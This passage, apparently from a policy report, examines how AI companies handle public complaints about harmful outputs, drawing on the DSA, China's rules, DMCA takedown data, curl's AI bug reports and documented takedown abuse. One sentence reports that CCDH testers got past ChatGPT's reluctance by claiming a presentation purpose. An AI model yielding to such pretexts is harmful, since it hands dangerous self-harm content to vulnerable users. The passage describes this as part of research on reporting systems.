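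According to OpenAI's 2024 report, reviewers first check reported material against the company's own terms and policies. If they find no breach and the sender has alleged a legal violation, they consider the law. This order helps the woman with the wrong dose, because her complaint is about safety and might fail as a claim that the output was illegal.

The remedies in that report are less useful to her. OpenAI may close an account, disable the link to a shared conversation, block a search result or remove a custom GPT from its store. These actions all apply to something a user made or a website published, and none changes what the model tells the next person. OpenAI does not present the list as complete, and may well use the reports it receives to improve its models, but the sender has no way of knowing whether it does.

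The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting system in September 2025. Its researchers created a ChatGPT account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. They reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, they got one reply in two weeks. It arrived after seven days and did not identify which report it was answering.

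The test covered one account and one batch of reports, and the researchers sometimes overcame ChatGPT's reluctance by saying the material was for a presentation. They could see only the girl's inbox, so OpenAI may have reviewed all 20 answers without their knowing. None of this explains why she got no reply. Where Article 16 applies, it requires a company to acknowledge a report and make a decision, although *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that the company need not explain a decision to leave the material up. Article 16 may not have applied here, because dangerous advice to a teenager is not always illegal and a generated answer may not count as hosted content.

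OpenAI publishes its figures on notices in a spreadsheet that accompanies its annual transparency report. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the notices tab, and two of the conventions could easily mislead readers.

OpenAI groups notices by the violation the sender alleged. If a reviewer finds a different violation, OpenAI acts on that one but leaves the notice in its original category. A large count for self-harm would therefore mean that many notices alleged it, and some of those notices may have led to no action. The categories also do not separate answers the model wrote from material users supplied.

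The median times need similar care. For a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 reports with a median of two hours and another has 10 reports with a median of 200 hours. The category's published median would be 101 hours, although the median for all 1,010 reports would be close to two hours. A published median of zero hours means that OpenAI acted within one to 30 minutes. OpenAI gives no median for a category with only one notice.

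OpenAI received no orders from EU member states to act against illegal content in either the 2024 or the 2025 reporting period. Private senders, including trusted flaggers, were therefore the main outside source of complaints under the DSA. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page displays the 126,597 reports the company made to a US child-protection centre in the first half of 2026, but readers have to open the DSA files to learn about notices from the public.

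### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, which adds a layer of supervision above this system. According to the announcement, reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts, including by searching the web, and it therefore qualifies as an online search engine. It also had far more than the 45 million monthly EU users at which the strictest rules begin. OpenAI puts the average for ChatGPT's search feature at 185.6 million in the six months to the end of September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

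By January 2027 OpenAI must assess the systemic risks of the service, including illegal content and harm to minors or to users' physical and mental well-being, and act to reduce them. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* (2026) lists annual independent audits and a separate compliance function among other duties. OpenAI must also repeat the risk assessment before it releases any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover (Burges Salmon, *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, 2026).

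These duties could make a notice matter more, because a company that has to assess threats to physical well-being should want to know how often people report wrong doses. But they do not entitle the sender to a better answer.

The rules may still not apply to answers that ChatGPT gives without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine point to Snapchat, whose designation covered its social network but not its messaging service. Law professor Marco Bassini raises the same doubt in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, published in Il Sole 24 Ore.

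### Is a generated answer hosted content?

For ChatGPT, the Commission has now rejected Zhang's 2024 argument that language models fall outside the DSA because they are not intermediary services. But Article 16 still applies only where the service stores information that a user provided and asked it to store.

Suppose ChatGPT produces a false bribery claim like the one about Brian Hood, and assume that the claim is illegal in the country where he complains. His position depends on where the claim appears:

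- If somebody wrote it into a public custom GPT, Article 16 very probably applies, because a user supplied the words and asked OpenAI to store them.
- If a user got the claim in a chat and shared the conversation through a link, the user asked for the storage but the model wrote the words.
- If ChatGPT's search tool found the claim on a website, a third party wrote it, and the answer depends on whether a search engine is a host.
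- If the model composed the claim in a private chat, the case for Article 16 is at its weakest.

The main objection to that last case, made by Hacker and his co-authors in 2023, is that the model provides the text, not the user. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, Hacker's group relied on a ruling by the EU's highest court that a service can stop being a host if it abandons its neutral position, for example by promoting what its users post. Writing the text is a much greater departure from neutrality than promoting it.

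Lorente and Gardhouse concede that outputs do not meet the definition of hosted content. They can count even prompts as hosted only by arguing that users implicitly ask OpenAI to store them, since people expect to return to old conversations. Even if a court accepted this, the argument would cover only the prompt, and Hood would be complaining about the reply.

Jacob Schaal and two co-authors argue in Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) that chatbots engage in hosting when they store users' feedback to personalise later results. Storing feedback might make the company a host for some purposes, but it does not make the model's next answer something the user provided.

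Joan Barata, a visiting law professor in Porto, doubted before the designation that ChatGPT fits any of the DSA's three main categories. Jahangir (2025), in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, also quotes him as saying that some of a chatbot's content policies are not written rules, because developers implement them at the technical level. A person who reports an output may therefore have no rule to cite.

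Bassini and Andrea Palumbo accept most of these objections in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) but would still apply the DSA, or a special regime based on it, to generative AI. Companies would take on duties covering notice and action, trusted flaggers and risk assessments, and in return get the liability protection that hosts have. Bassini and Palumbo think this is fairer than strict liability for the output of a black box. They also see a gap in the AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models do not cover the chat interface, where a company might add warnings or interrupt a dangerous conversation.

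The trade would give people a right to have their notices processed. But if a chatbot company had a host's liability exemption for its own system's answers, the first patient to receive a wrong dose might have a weaker claim, because nobody had yet sent a notice. A legislature could require the procedure without granting the exemption.

For now, OpenAI largely acts as though the Article 16 procedure applies. Its 2025 cover letter includes the ordinary ChatGPT interface among the services covered and defines notices as submissions under that article. This helps people who send reports, but OpenAI can stop accepting notices about generated answers if the law does not require it to accept them.

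### China's rule for generative AI

China has a complaints rule specifically for generative AI. It is part of the interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published on 13 July 2023 (*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, 2023). Providers of services to the public in mainland China must offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, handle complaints promptly and tell people the result. These duties do not depend on who supplied the content, so they apply whether or not a chatbot counts as a host.

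When a provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and report it to the authorities. It must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Neither section 512 nor Article 16 imposes a comparable duty to change the system that produced the material.

Under the April 2023 draft, if a user reported a prohibited output, the provider would have had to filter it and, within three months, use further training or similar means to prevent the model from generating it again. The final measures kept the duty to correct the model but dropped the deadline.

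Three months is a long time for a model to keep giving a tenfold dose, although the filter was supposed to block that answer in the meantime. It might also be too short to guarantee that a model will never repeat an error it makes once in a thousand answers. China's prohibited content includes political speech, so people can use the same complaints channel to report dangerous medical advice or an answer that criticises the government.

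## How many notices arrive, and how many are mistaken

A complaints channel works only if someone can handle the complaints it receives. American copyright holders have been able to send takedown notices since 1998, and the cost of sending one has since fallen almost to nothing. Their experience is the best available evidence of how many flags an AI company might get from the public and how many would be right. Software bug reports, which many people now write with AI, are a more recent source of evidence.

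### From hundreds of requests to billions

A takedown notice is a message containing one or more requests, each a claim about one item, usually a web address. Some notices contain tens of thousands of requests.

In the early years, people found infringing copies and wrote notices by hand. According to a review of takedown research by CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, a 2006 study by Jennifer Urban and Laura Quilter found only 734 notices to Google between March 2002 and August 2005. Around that time, some rights holders and the enforcement companies they hired began using bots to search the web for titles or artists' names and generate notices automatically.

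The table shows what followed. The figures up to 2012 come from Seng's (2014) census of half a million notices, and those for 2013 and 2014 come from Urban and colleagues. The last figure comes from TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* and covers only Google Search.

| Period | What Google received |
|---|---|
| 2001–2008 | 1,354 requests about search results |
| 2009 | 4,275 notices |
| 2012 | 441,370 notices, containing over 54 million requests |
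| 2013 | Over 230 million requests |
| 2014 | 345 million requests |
| 2025 | Over 5 billion requests |

By June 2026 the running total for Google Search was close to 18 billion, according to *Google's Top DMCA Sender Plateaus at 70M Takedowns per Week*. More than a third came from Link-Busters, a Dutch company that works for book publishers.

That total overstates the number of pirated pages. Google's *Content removals due to copyright visible changes* explains that the company counts repeat requests for the same address. Many requests also concern pages that Google isn't showing to anyone. According to TorrentFreak, Google removed about 54 percent of the addresses reported in 2025. Another 35 percent were not yet in its index, so Google put them on a list to keep them out. Senders had already reported about 8 percent, and Google declined to act on roughly 3 percent.

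Most services receive far fewer. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, got 21 requests and Reddit got 176. Nine of the 29 services that Urban and colleagues heard from received fewer than 100 notices in 2013. But the volume can jump. Another service went from fewer than ten notices a month in about 2009 to more than a million requests a month.

An AI company may be more exposed to such a jump than a web host. A copyright bot has to find a copy that somebody posted, but a bot that reported chatbot errors could keep asking questions until an answer looked wrong.

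### Classic, Auto and Plus

Urban and colleagues sort services into three types. Most of those they heard from were "DMCA Classic" services, which typically get dozens or hundreds of notices a year and have a person review them. "DMCA Auto" services get tens of thousands or even millions, and use software to process most of them. "DMCA Plus" services do more than section 512 requires, for example by filtering uploads before anyone complains or by letting favoured rights holders delete material directly. Only nine of the 29 services used Auto or Plus measures, but they included some of the dominant companies in their fields.

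Automation by senders and automation by services reinforce each other. When rights holders automate their searches, a large service gets more requests than its staff can read, so it builds software to process them. It then encourages trusted senders to submit in bulk, because bulk submissions are easier to handle, and sending even more requests then takes less work. Members of Google's trusted-sender programme made 95.4 percent of the requests in the 2013 data that Urban and colleagues studied. Some Auto services later adopt Plus measures to control the volume, although the researchers had too few cases to be sure this is a trend.

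By then, the sender's software matches a title, the service's software accepts the match, and a person sees only the small share of requests that one of the programs picks out. Both senders and services told the researchers that automated systems make mistakes. The senders accepted some inaccuracy as a consequence of large-scale enforcement.

Several Classic services had refused to introduce web forms because they feared that forms would attract bots. The evidence for this is weak. A few services got more notices after adding a form, but others saw no significant change, and notices were increasing anyway. Services that used forms said they improved the quality of complaints. An AI developer therefore has little reason to hide its reporting form, though it will probably need to limit bulk submissions.

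Most services have little spare capacity. The largest review team in the interviews had 30 full-time positions, and most services had between one and three. A small company that offers a chatbot built on someone else's model would probably be in the Classic group. If legislators wrote its duties with ChatGPT in mind, the company might have to buy software to handle more complaints than it ever gets.

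### Checking the requests by hand

To find out how accurate the automated requests were, Urban and colleagues collected every notice sent to Lumen, a public archive, from May to October 2013. These 288,675 notices contained about 108 million requests. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, all of which appeared to be automated, and a team that included law students at Berkeley compared each claim with the material it targeted.

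In 4.2 percent of the requests, the targeted material was plainly not the work that the sender claimed to own. One enforcement company, acting for the television network HBO, reported an episode of the comedy *New Girl* as a copy of the series *Girls*. The British recording industry's trade body reported a film called *The House of Usher* as infringing the work of the singer Usher. If the same rate held across all 108 million requests, about 4.5 million had this fault, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million.

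The reviewers also found that 28.4 percent of requests raised questions about their validity, the source of the often-repeated "nearly 30 percent" figure. The largest group, 15.4 percent of all requests, might not have met the statute's requirements for a notice. Almost all of these failed to identify either the owner's work or the infringing copy clearly enough. Often the address given led to a page of search results listing many items. One led to the 397th page of results, and the work was not there. Another 7.3 percent of requests had features suggesting fair use, and 2.3 percent concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark.

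Google's form almost eliminated missing signatures and missing statements of good faith, because senders could not submit a request without them. It did nothing to help senders with the harder task of identifying the work and the copy at issue. A form for AI flags could likewise require a model name and a ticked box about accuracy, and still produce reports that no reviewer could use.

Some senders didn't check that the sites they targeted still existed. The researchers found that one enforcement company, MarkMonitor, had sent more than 57,000 requests to remove links to four large file-sharing sites long after the sites closed in 2012. Link-Busters, now the largest sender, had sent about 1,700. TorrentFreak now credits Link-Busters with a good record for accuracy, partly because it targets only a small set of piracy sites.

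### Half the complaints from one person

Urban and colleagues suspected that requests from large entertainment companies were obscuring how everyone else used the system, so they drew a second random sample, of 1,732 requests to Google Image Search. Individuals and small businesses had sent most of these, apparently without bots. A larger share of this sample, 70.2 percent, raised serious questions about validity.

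One person, whom the researchers call by the pseudonym Ella Miller, sent 52.9 percent of the sample. She was in a dispute over modelling photographs, and most of her requests targeted forum threads and blog posts that she considered defamatory or threatening. None was a proper copyright complaint. Across all the Google services in the archive, she made nearly a million requests in six months, though she filed most of them under a legal heading other than copyright.

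Without her requests, 36.8 percent of the image search sample was questionable. Her requests therefore account for most of the 70.2 percent, but the remaining senders still had a higher share of questionable requests than the bots had on web search, and they made different mistakes.

| Reason for doubt | Web search | Image search without Miller |
|---|---|---|
| May not meet the statute's requirements, mostly through poor identification | 15.4% | 2.9% |
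| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 11.6% |
| Not a copyright complaint | 2.3% | 15.1% |
| Any reason for doubt | 28.4% | 36.8% |

People who sent notices on their own behalf usually identified the right picture but often misunderstood what the procedure was for. Many wanted a photograph of themselves removed for privacy, which copyright law generally does not cover. In 6.1 percent of the requests, the sender was the subject of the photograph and so might not have owned the copyright.

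A public channel for AI outputs would probably get more notices of this second kind. The woman who got the wrong dose of heart medicine can copy the exact answer, but she may not know whether it breaks a rule. Miller's requests also show the risk of ranking problems by the number of complaints, since one unhappy person can send half the messages in a queue, whether or not she means to abuse the system.

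### Questionable requests and wrong ones

The 30 percent figure includes takedown requests that are questionable but that, the researchers say, cannot be called invalid without further investigation. For example, a video that uses part of a song might be fair use, or a court might find that it took too much. Only the 4.2 percent of requests that targeted the wrong work were clearly mistaken.

The true figure for web search could also be higher than the sample suggests. Reviewers could not examine the targeted material in 26 percent of cases, usually because it was gone, and they assumed the sender was right unless they had other information. Google also excludes duplicate requests, and some of the requests it refuses, from the archive.

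Critics have focused on where the data came from. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that news reports applied the 30 percent figure to all piracy notices, when nearly all the notices in the archive went to Google. The objection is correct, and Urban and colleagues give the same warning. Google received 99.4 percent of the notices, and the archive leaves out YouTube. Google also helped fund the research, though the researchers say no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication.

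A critic on a University of Akron blog also objects that 1,826 requests is a small sample of 108 million and questions how the researchers chose it. These objections are weaker. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points however large the pool is. The critic distrusts the "tranches" into which the researchers divided the data, but the web search figures come from a random sample of the whole set. The image search tranche included every request to that service, and the researchers sampled it at random.

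Studies of other services would help more than a larger sample of the same requests. Niva Elkin-Koren, Sharon Bar-Ziv and Nati Perl, at the University of Haifa, used the same collection to examine notices about Israeli websites. Their study covers another country but still relies largely on complaints to Google.

The companies' own figures do not establish how many notices are mistaken. Microsoft says that its search engine, Bing, accepted 99.71 percent of the 254.7 million addresses in copyright requests in the first half of 2026, but it counts only requests that met its requirements. Wikimedia refused 76 percent of its 21 requests in 2014, and Reddit refused 62 percent of its 176. People who write to Wikipedia are unlikely to be hundreds of times more careless than those who write to Bing. Refusal rates depend on who complains and how closely the service checks, so a low rate is poor evidence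 that the notices are accurate. OpenAI's European categories are based on what senders alleged, so they do not show how often the senders were right either.

### AI-written bug reports

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data with billions of installations, have received both bad and good automated reports within about a year. For years the project paid people who found vulnerabilities. In 2025, people began sending it large numbers of reports written with AI. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, shows that the function blamed in one of these reports did not exist and that the crash it described had never happened.

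In May 2025 Stenberg announced that everyone who reported a security problem would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would immediately ban anyone who sent junk. He said in the statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that the project had not yet seen one valid report made with AI help. The new rules did not solve the problem. According to the technology news site LWN, people admitted to using AI in three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. A banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Publicly shaming people helped somewhat, but not enough.

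Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026. It had also left HackerOne, the platform where it received them, but returned in March. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were then arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and that almost all involved AI. But 15 to 16 percent were now confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the flood of AI reports. More of the others than before identified real bugs that were not security risks.

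HackerOne saw a similar increase across its customers. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, its co-founder Alex Rice (2026) reports 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76 percent on a year earlier. About 25 percent were valid, the same share as before, which means roughly 11,700 valid reports that month, compared with about 6,700 a year earlier. Companies were fixing only 19 percent more vulnerabilities, so the backlog reached a record. HackerOne sells tools for sorting reports and has an interest in describing a crisis, but curl's experience supports the main point.

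Not everyone was getting better reports. The software group Nextcloud suspended its bounty programme in April 2026 because of a huge increase in poor ones, according to *Bug bounty businesses bombarded with AI slop*. It is hard to say why curl's reports improved, because within a few months the AI tools had got better and curl had stopped paying the rewards that attracted careless reporters.

The platforms responded by making senders more accountable and automating their own handling of reports. HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* describes a new code of conduct under which researchers are responsible for the quality of a report even if a tool wrote the first draft. Bounty companies introduced stricter background checks. HackerOne also uses an AI system to classify reports, find duplicates and help check whether the claims are true. DMCA Auto was a similar response, but HackerOne's software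 tries to test the claim before anyone acts on it.

Better reports did not reduce curl's workload. Stenberg says each one takes hours to days to handle, and good ones take longer because a reviewer can dismiss an invented function quickly but has to think about a real bug. Several people often run the same tools and send the same finding in different words. In October 2026, curl received about ten reports a day for a time (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*, 24 October). In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that curl should not ignore every report written with AI, because most are accurate and ignoring a real vulnerability would leave users exposed.

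From 26 October curl asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in public, and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, calls this part of a survival strategy. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years had turned out to be less serious, and publishing them lets outsiders help assess and fix them. An AI company could not copy this directly, since a report may contain someone's medical history or a prompt that other people could misuse.

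A few days later, curl got an email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. Anthropic rated 44 of them low and one medium (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). By 14 November, the maintainers had confirmed five as vulnerabilities and judged almost all the rest to be ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). Most of the reports therefore described real bugs that the scanner had misclassified as vulnerabilities. A chatbot user could similarly report a clumsy answer as a dangerous one.

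### A million flags

Only 15 to 25 percent of bug reports are valid vulnerabilities, even though the people who file them usually know something about software. Anyone can press a flag button, including by accident or because they dislike an answer, so serious problems would probably make up a much smaller share of flags.

Suppose a company gets a million flags in a year, of which 1,000 concern something serious. It uses software for triage, or sorting flags before anyone reviews them in full. The software catches 90 percent of the serious flags and wrongly passes 5 percent of the others, so reviewers receive 900 serious flags and 49,950 that are not serious. Only 1.8 percent of the flags they see are serious, and the software has discarded the other 100 serious flags.

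The general formula is:

*share serious after triage = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)*

Here *s* is the share of all flags that are serious, *c* is the share of serious flags that the software catches, and *f* is the share of other flags that it wrongly passes. When *s* is very small, *f* matters much more than *c*. If the software caught every serious flag, the share of serious flags among those reaching reviewers would rise only from 1.8 to 2 percent. If it still caught 90 percent of serious flags but wrongly passed 0.5 percent of the others instead of 5 percent, that share would rise to about 15 percent, close to what curl's maintainers see.

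The cost of *f* is mostly staff time. At Elastic, a software company with its own bounty programme, a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. At that rate, the 50,850 flags that get through triage would take one person 13 to 25 years. Many flags would need much less time than a bug report, but checking a medical answer might require a pharmacist.

The company can save some of that work by grouping flags about the same fault. If 50 people report the same wrong dose, software that misses one flag in ten will probably still pass most of them, so the company learns about the fault. If only one person reports a fault, the software may miss it entirely. Grouping can also tempt the company to treat 50 flags as 50 independent reports, when they might all come from one sender like Miller or from several people running the same tool.

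### When a true notice looks false

A few retries are unlikely to reveal a rare fault such as the tenfold dose, and even a much longer check can mislead. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 tries, the chance of not seeing it in 100 retries is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90 percent. A reviewer who retries 100 times will feel that she has been thorough, but she will close about nine in ten true notices of such a fault.

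This could badly distort a company's figures. Suppose it gets 2,000 notices about faults of this kind, half of them true, and retries each one 100 times. It will fail to reproduce a fault for all 1,000 false notices and for about 905 of the true ones. If it records all of these as mistaken, it will report that 95 percent of its notices were wrong, when the real figure is 50 percent. Managers who believed that number might cut the review team.

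Catching 95 percent of such faults would take about 3,000 retries per notice, or 6 million answers for all 2,000 notices. Software can generate that many answers, but it would also have to mark them. If the marking program wrongly failed one good answer in 1,000, it would find about three apparent faults in a typical false notice. A person would then have to check those three answers, which is far easier than reading all 3,000.

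More retries will not help if the reviewer is testing under the wrong conditions. The fault may appear only in an older version of the model, or after a long conversation in which the user has mentioned kidney disease. Without those details, the reviewer might never see it, even if the user would get the same wrong answer every time. The company's log of the conversation, if it has one, can at least show that the model gave the answer.

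Urban and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because they could not examine the targets of 26 percent of the web search requests. They gave the sender the benefit of the doubt, which probably made takedown notices look more accurate than they were. An AI company makes the opposite assumption if it treats a notice as mistaken whenever it cannot reproduce the fault. It would do better to record such notices as unconfirmed and recheck them if someone else reports the same answer.

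## Notices sent for private advantage

Most of the mistaken notices described so far came from careless software or from people who misunderstood the procedure. Other senders gain from the removal and either know their claim is false or don't care whether it is. They have exploited copyright takedown for years, and an AI company that acts on complaints without checking them should expect similar abuse.

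### What a removal is worth

For somebody who cares only about the result, a notice is a bet. It is worth sending when

*r × V > k + d × F*

Here *r* is the chance that the service removes the material, *V* is what the removal is worth to the sender, and *k* is the cost of the notice. *d* is the chance that someone makes the sender pay for a false claim, and *F* is the size of that payment. The truth of the claim matters only through its effect on *r* and *d*. If the service doesn't check, *r* is about the same for true and false notices, and if nobody sues, *d* is close to zero.

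Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, found dozens of freelancers offering takedowns on Fiverr, some for as little as €20 a request. Reputation firms charge much more. Rueckert (2023), in *The Gravediggers*, reports that a Mexican union leader paid one firm €110,000 and asked it to remove roughly 300 articles, or about €370 an article. At that price, €20 notices pay for themselves if more than about one in 18 succeeds. A sender who automates the work can break even at a much lower success rate.

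### Removing a competitor

According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), two men in Vietnam used at least 65 Google accounts to send false copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. They appeared to be connected with websites that sold printed T-shirts, and their targets were mainly other T-shirt sellers. They claimed to represent Amazon, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk, among others. One notice supposedly sent for Musk concerned a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes entered phrases like "this is funny game" as the company name. With each notice, they swore under penalty of perjury that they had the authority to send it, as Google's form required.

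Google removed many of the pages before it or their owners realized what was happening. One retailer had more than 35,000 web addresses targeted between August and December 2022 and lost over $5 million in revenue. Google estimated its own loss from that customer at $2 million to $3 million. Google's blog post *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* mentions the removal of over 100,000 businesses' websites, but the figure in the complaint is for individual pages, almost a third of which belonged to that retailer.

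At the time, Google was handling takedown requests for more than 600 million web addresses a year. The men's 117,000 false claims, sent over several years, equal about 0.02 percent of one year's total. A company that judged its reporting channel by the overall share of bad notices would have missed these claims.

The defendants never answered the lawsuit, so Judge Edward Davila granted Google a default judgment in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024). His injunction forbids them to send false notices or open new Google accounts, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). Google could have sought millions of dollars but asked for no money, and according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*, the injunction is unlikely to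 have much effect on other scammers.

### Back-dated copies

A person who wants to hide a critical article can try to have it removed with a false copyright notice. They copy the article to another website, backdate the copy, and report the original as the infringing version. They then delete the copy, so that if the notice succeeds, neither version remains online.

Shreya Tewari, a researcher at the Lumen archive, found nearly 34,000 notices that appeared to use this technique. Only 30 senders submitted them and targeted 550 domains, mostly online news sites, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). The targeted articles generally concerned allegations such as corruption and sexual harassment.

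Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation management firm, sold removals of this kind. Rueckert and other journalists obtained nearly 50,000 of its internal documents, which named about 1,500 current and former clients. One client, the founder of a Mexican technology group, paid more than €12,000 and requested the removal of 13 news articles and three search terms. An article in the small Mexican outlet Página 66 had linked one of the group's companies to corruption and tax fraud. Its author, Daniel Sánchez, ignored a first demand, which cited European privacy law and supposedly came from an EU compliance department. A month later someone sent his American web host a copyright notice with a back-dated copy of the article. The host told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site, and he removed it.

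*Dark Ops Undercovered*, by Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that hosts independent media, traced 92 complaints in Lumen to websites that Eliminalia had registered to imitate news outlets. Qurium found that 72 percent of the targeted articles were still online. The complaints about those articles may still have succeeded, because the senders had asked Google to remove the articles from its search results. A delisted article stays online, but fewer people will find it.

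Some of these forgeries were easy to detect. One fake article was dated August 2013, but Eliminalia didn't register the website until April 2019. But demanding more proof from senders helps only if someone examines it. In 2016 Volokh found that nearly 200 of 700 court orders submitted to Google over four years were highly suspect, according to Harvard Law School's *Shine on*.

Even crude claims still worked in 2026. In June a sender using the name DRF Corporation got Google to remove a Press Gazette article about a casino marketing company from its search results by claiming that it was copied from a Reddit post, which was about a different subject. Waugh, who reported the case for Press Gazette, writes that Google restored the article after a few days but never told the publication it had been removed. DRF had filed more than 10,000 requests, and it is unclear who was behind the name. Google's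 general answer to such criticism is that the vast majority of its copyright removals come from senders with a record of valid requests.

### Extortion on YouTube

YouTube generally closes an account that collects more than two copyright "strikes", and a notice that the user does not contest counts as a strike. In January 2019 Christopher Brady, of Omaha, Nebraska, used this rule to threaten people who made videos about the game Minecraft. According to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), he sent false notices against two videos on each of two channels. He then demanded $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin from one owner, and $300 or $200 from the other. He threatened that if they refused, he would send more notices and YouTube would close their accounts. YouTube found out only because both owners made the demands public.

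That summer Brady sent four notices against a third channel. Its owner replied with a counter-notice, which included his home address and which YouTube had to forward to Brady. Six days after filing it, the owner announced that he had been the victim of "swatting", a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady was responsible.

YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady and accused him of sending at least two dozen false notices. He settled within about two months, agreeing to an injunction, a $25,000 payment and a public apology, in which he admitted sending dozens of false notices. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000* could not establish whether any of his victims would be compensated.

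Brady could make these threats because YouTube imposed a penalty after a fixed number of complaints. An AI company would make the same kind of threat possible if it removed a custom chatbot, or suspended the person who made it, after a set number of flags.

### Mass flagging

If a service treats the number of complaints as evidence, people have a reason to organise many complaints against an opponent, or to make one sender's complaints look as if they came from many people. Lumen's *Takedowns* describes a campaign against articles about a Russian Olympian. Almost 60,000 requests concerning her used one of nine stock descriptions. All nine first appeared in the archive on 14 February 2024, and each appeared in 7,100 to 7,400 notices. Thousands of people writing separately would be unlikely to produce such even numbers. Lumen's researcher considered and rejected the possibility that a legitimate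 company was using templates.

This campaign left a record because Google shares copyright notices with Lumen. But when hundreds of accounts report someone's post, outsiders usually can't see the reports. This kind of mass reporting seems to be for sale, since some of the Fiverr sellers Waugh found advertise a "mass report". People in search marketing also told Waugh that attackers send repeated notices against the same web address and can get it removed more than once.

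An AI company can see the flags it receives, so it is better placed than Lumen to notice repeated wording or a batch of new accounts. But it will also receive many similar flags for innocent reasons. If a chatbot tells a thousand people the same wrong dose, their complaints will probably look alike.

### Why the American penalty seldom deters

Section 512(f) makes anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing liable for the resulting damages and legal fees. It also applies to false counter-notices. The damages must result from an actual removal or, for a counter-notice, a restoration. Someone who sends 1,000 false notices, ten of which lead to removals, therefore owes nothing under this provision for the other 990.

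The word "knowingly" is a serious obstacle for victims. In *Rossi* (2004), a federal appeals court held that a film industry body needed only an honest belief that a website was infringing, even though it had not tried to download a film from the site. In *Lenz* (2015), which concerned a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the same court required senders to consider fair use before they complain. But it again required only that the sender's belief be sincere, not that it be reasonable. Goldman predicted at the time that a sender could defeat a lawsuit by testifying, "I thought about it and decided it probably didn't apply".

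He repeats that line in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next*, because a Massachusetts court decided a case in much that way in August 2026. Channel 781, a volunteer news group in Waltham, had posted clips of local government meetings. The public-access television station that recorded the meetings sent YouTube notices against 15 of the clips, after an employee had read an email about fair use and watched a YouTube video on the subject. The judge wrote that the employee's analysis "may have been deficient" but ruled for the station because the employee had made one. It would not have mattered if the station had wanted to censor the group.

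YouTube had disabled Channel 781's whole account days before a local election, according to EFF, the digital rights organisation that represents the group and plans to appeal. The Massachusetts judge declined to follow an earlier case, *Moonbug*, in which another court applied something closer to a negligence standard under the same statute.

Victims also have to pay for a lawsuit they will probably lose. Goldman's long list of section 512(f) rulings, most of them against the plaintiff, includes one in which the plaintiff had to pay the other side $91,000. The statute can also displace other remedies. In September 2026 an Oregon court let a section 512(f) claim over notices to Etsy and Shopify proceed, and for that reason dismissed a related claim about interference with business. The same month a Texas court held that section 512(f) allows only damages, not injunctions. Google's suit against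 the T-shirt sellers had also relied on breach of its terms of service, which people must accept to use its form. An AI company could attach similar terms to its own form.

Some senders do pay. TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* reports a settlement worth about $84,000 for each false notice. Bungie, a game studio, had to sue before it knew who had sent the notices, and took about three months to name the YouTuber responsible. Few victims can afford such an investigation, and even for those who can, an anonymous or foreign sender may never appear in court. If one false notice in 10,000 led to a payment of that size (an invented rate), the expected penalty, *d × F*, would be about $8 a notice, less than the Fiverr sellers charge to send one.

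Section 512(f) covers only copyright notices and counter-notices. A person who lied when flagging a chatbot's medical advice would not face even this penalty.

### Who would gain from a notice about an AI model?

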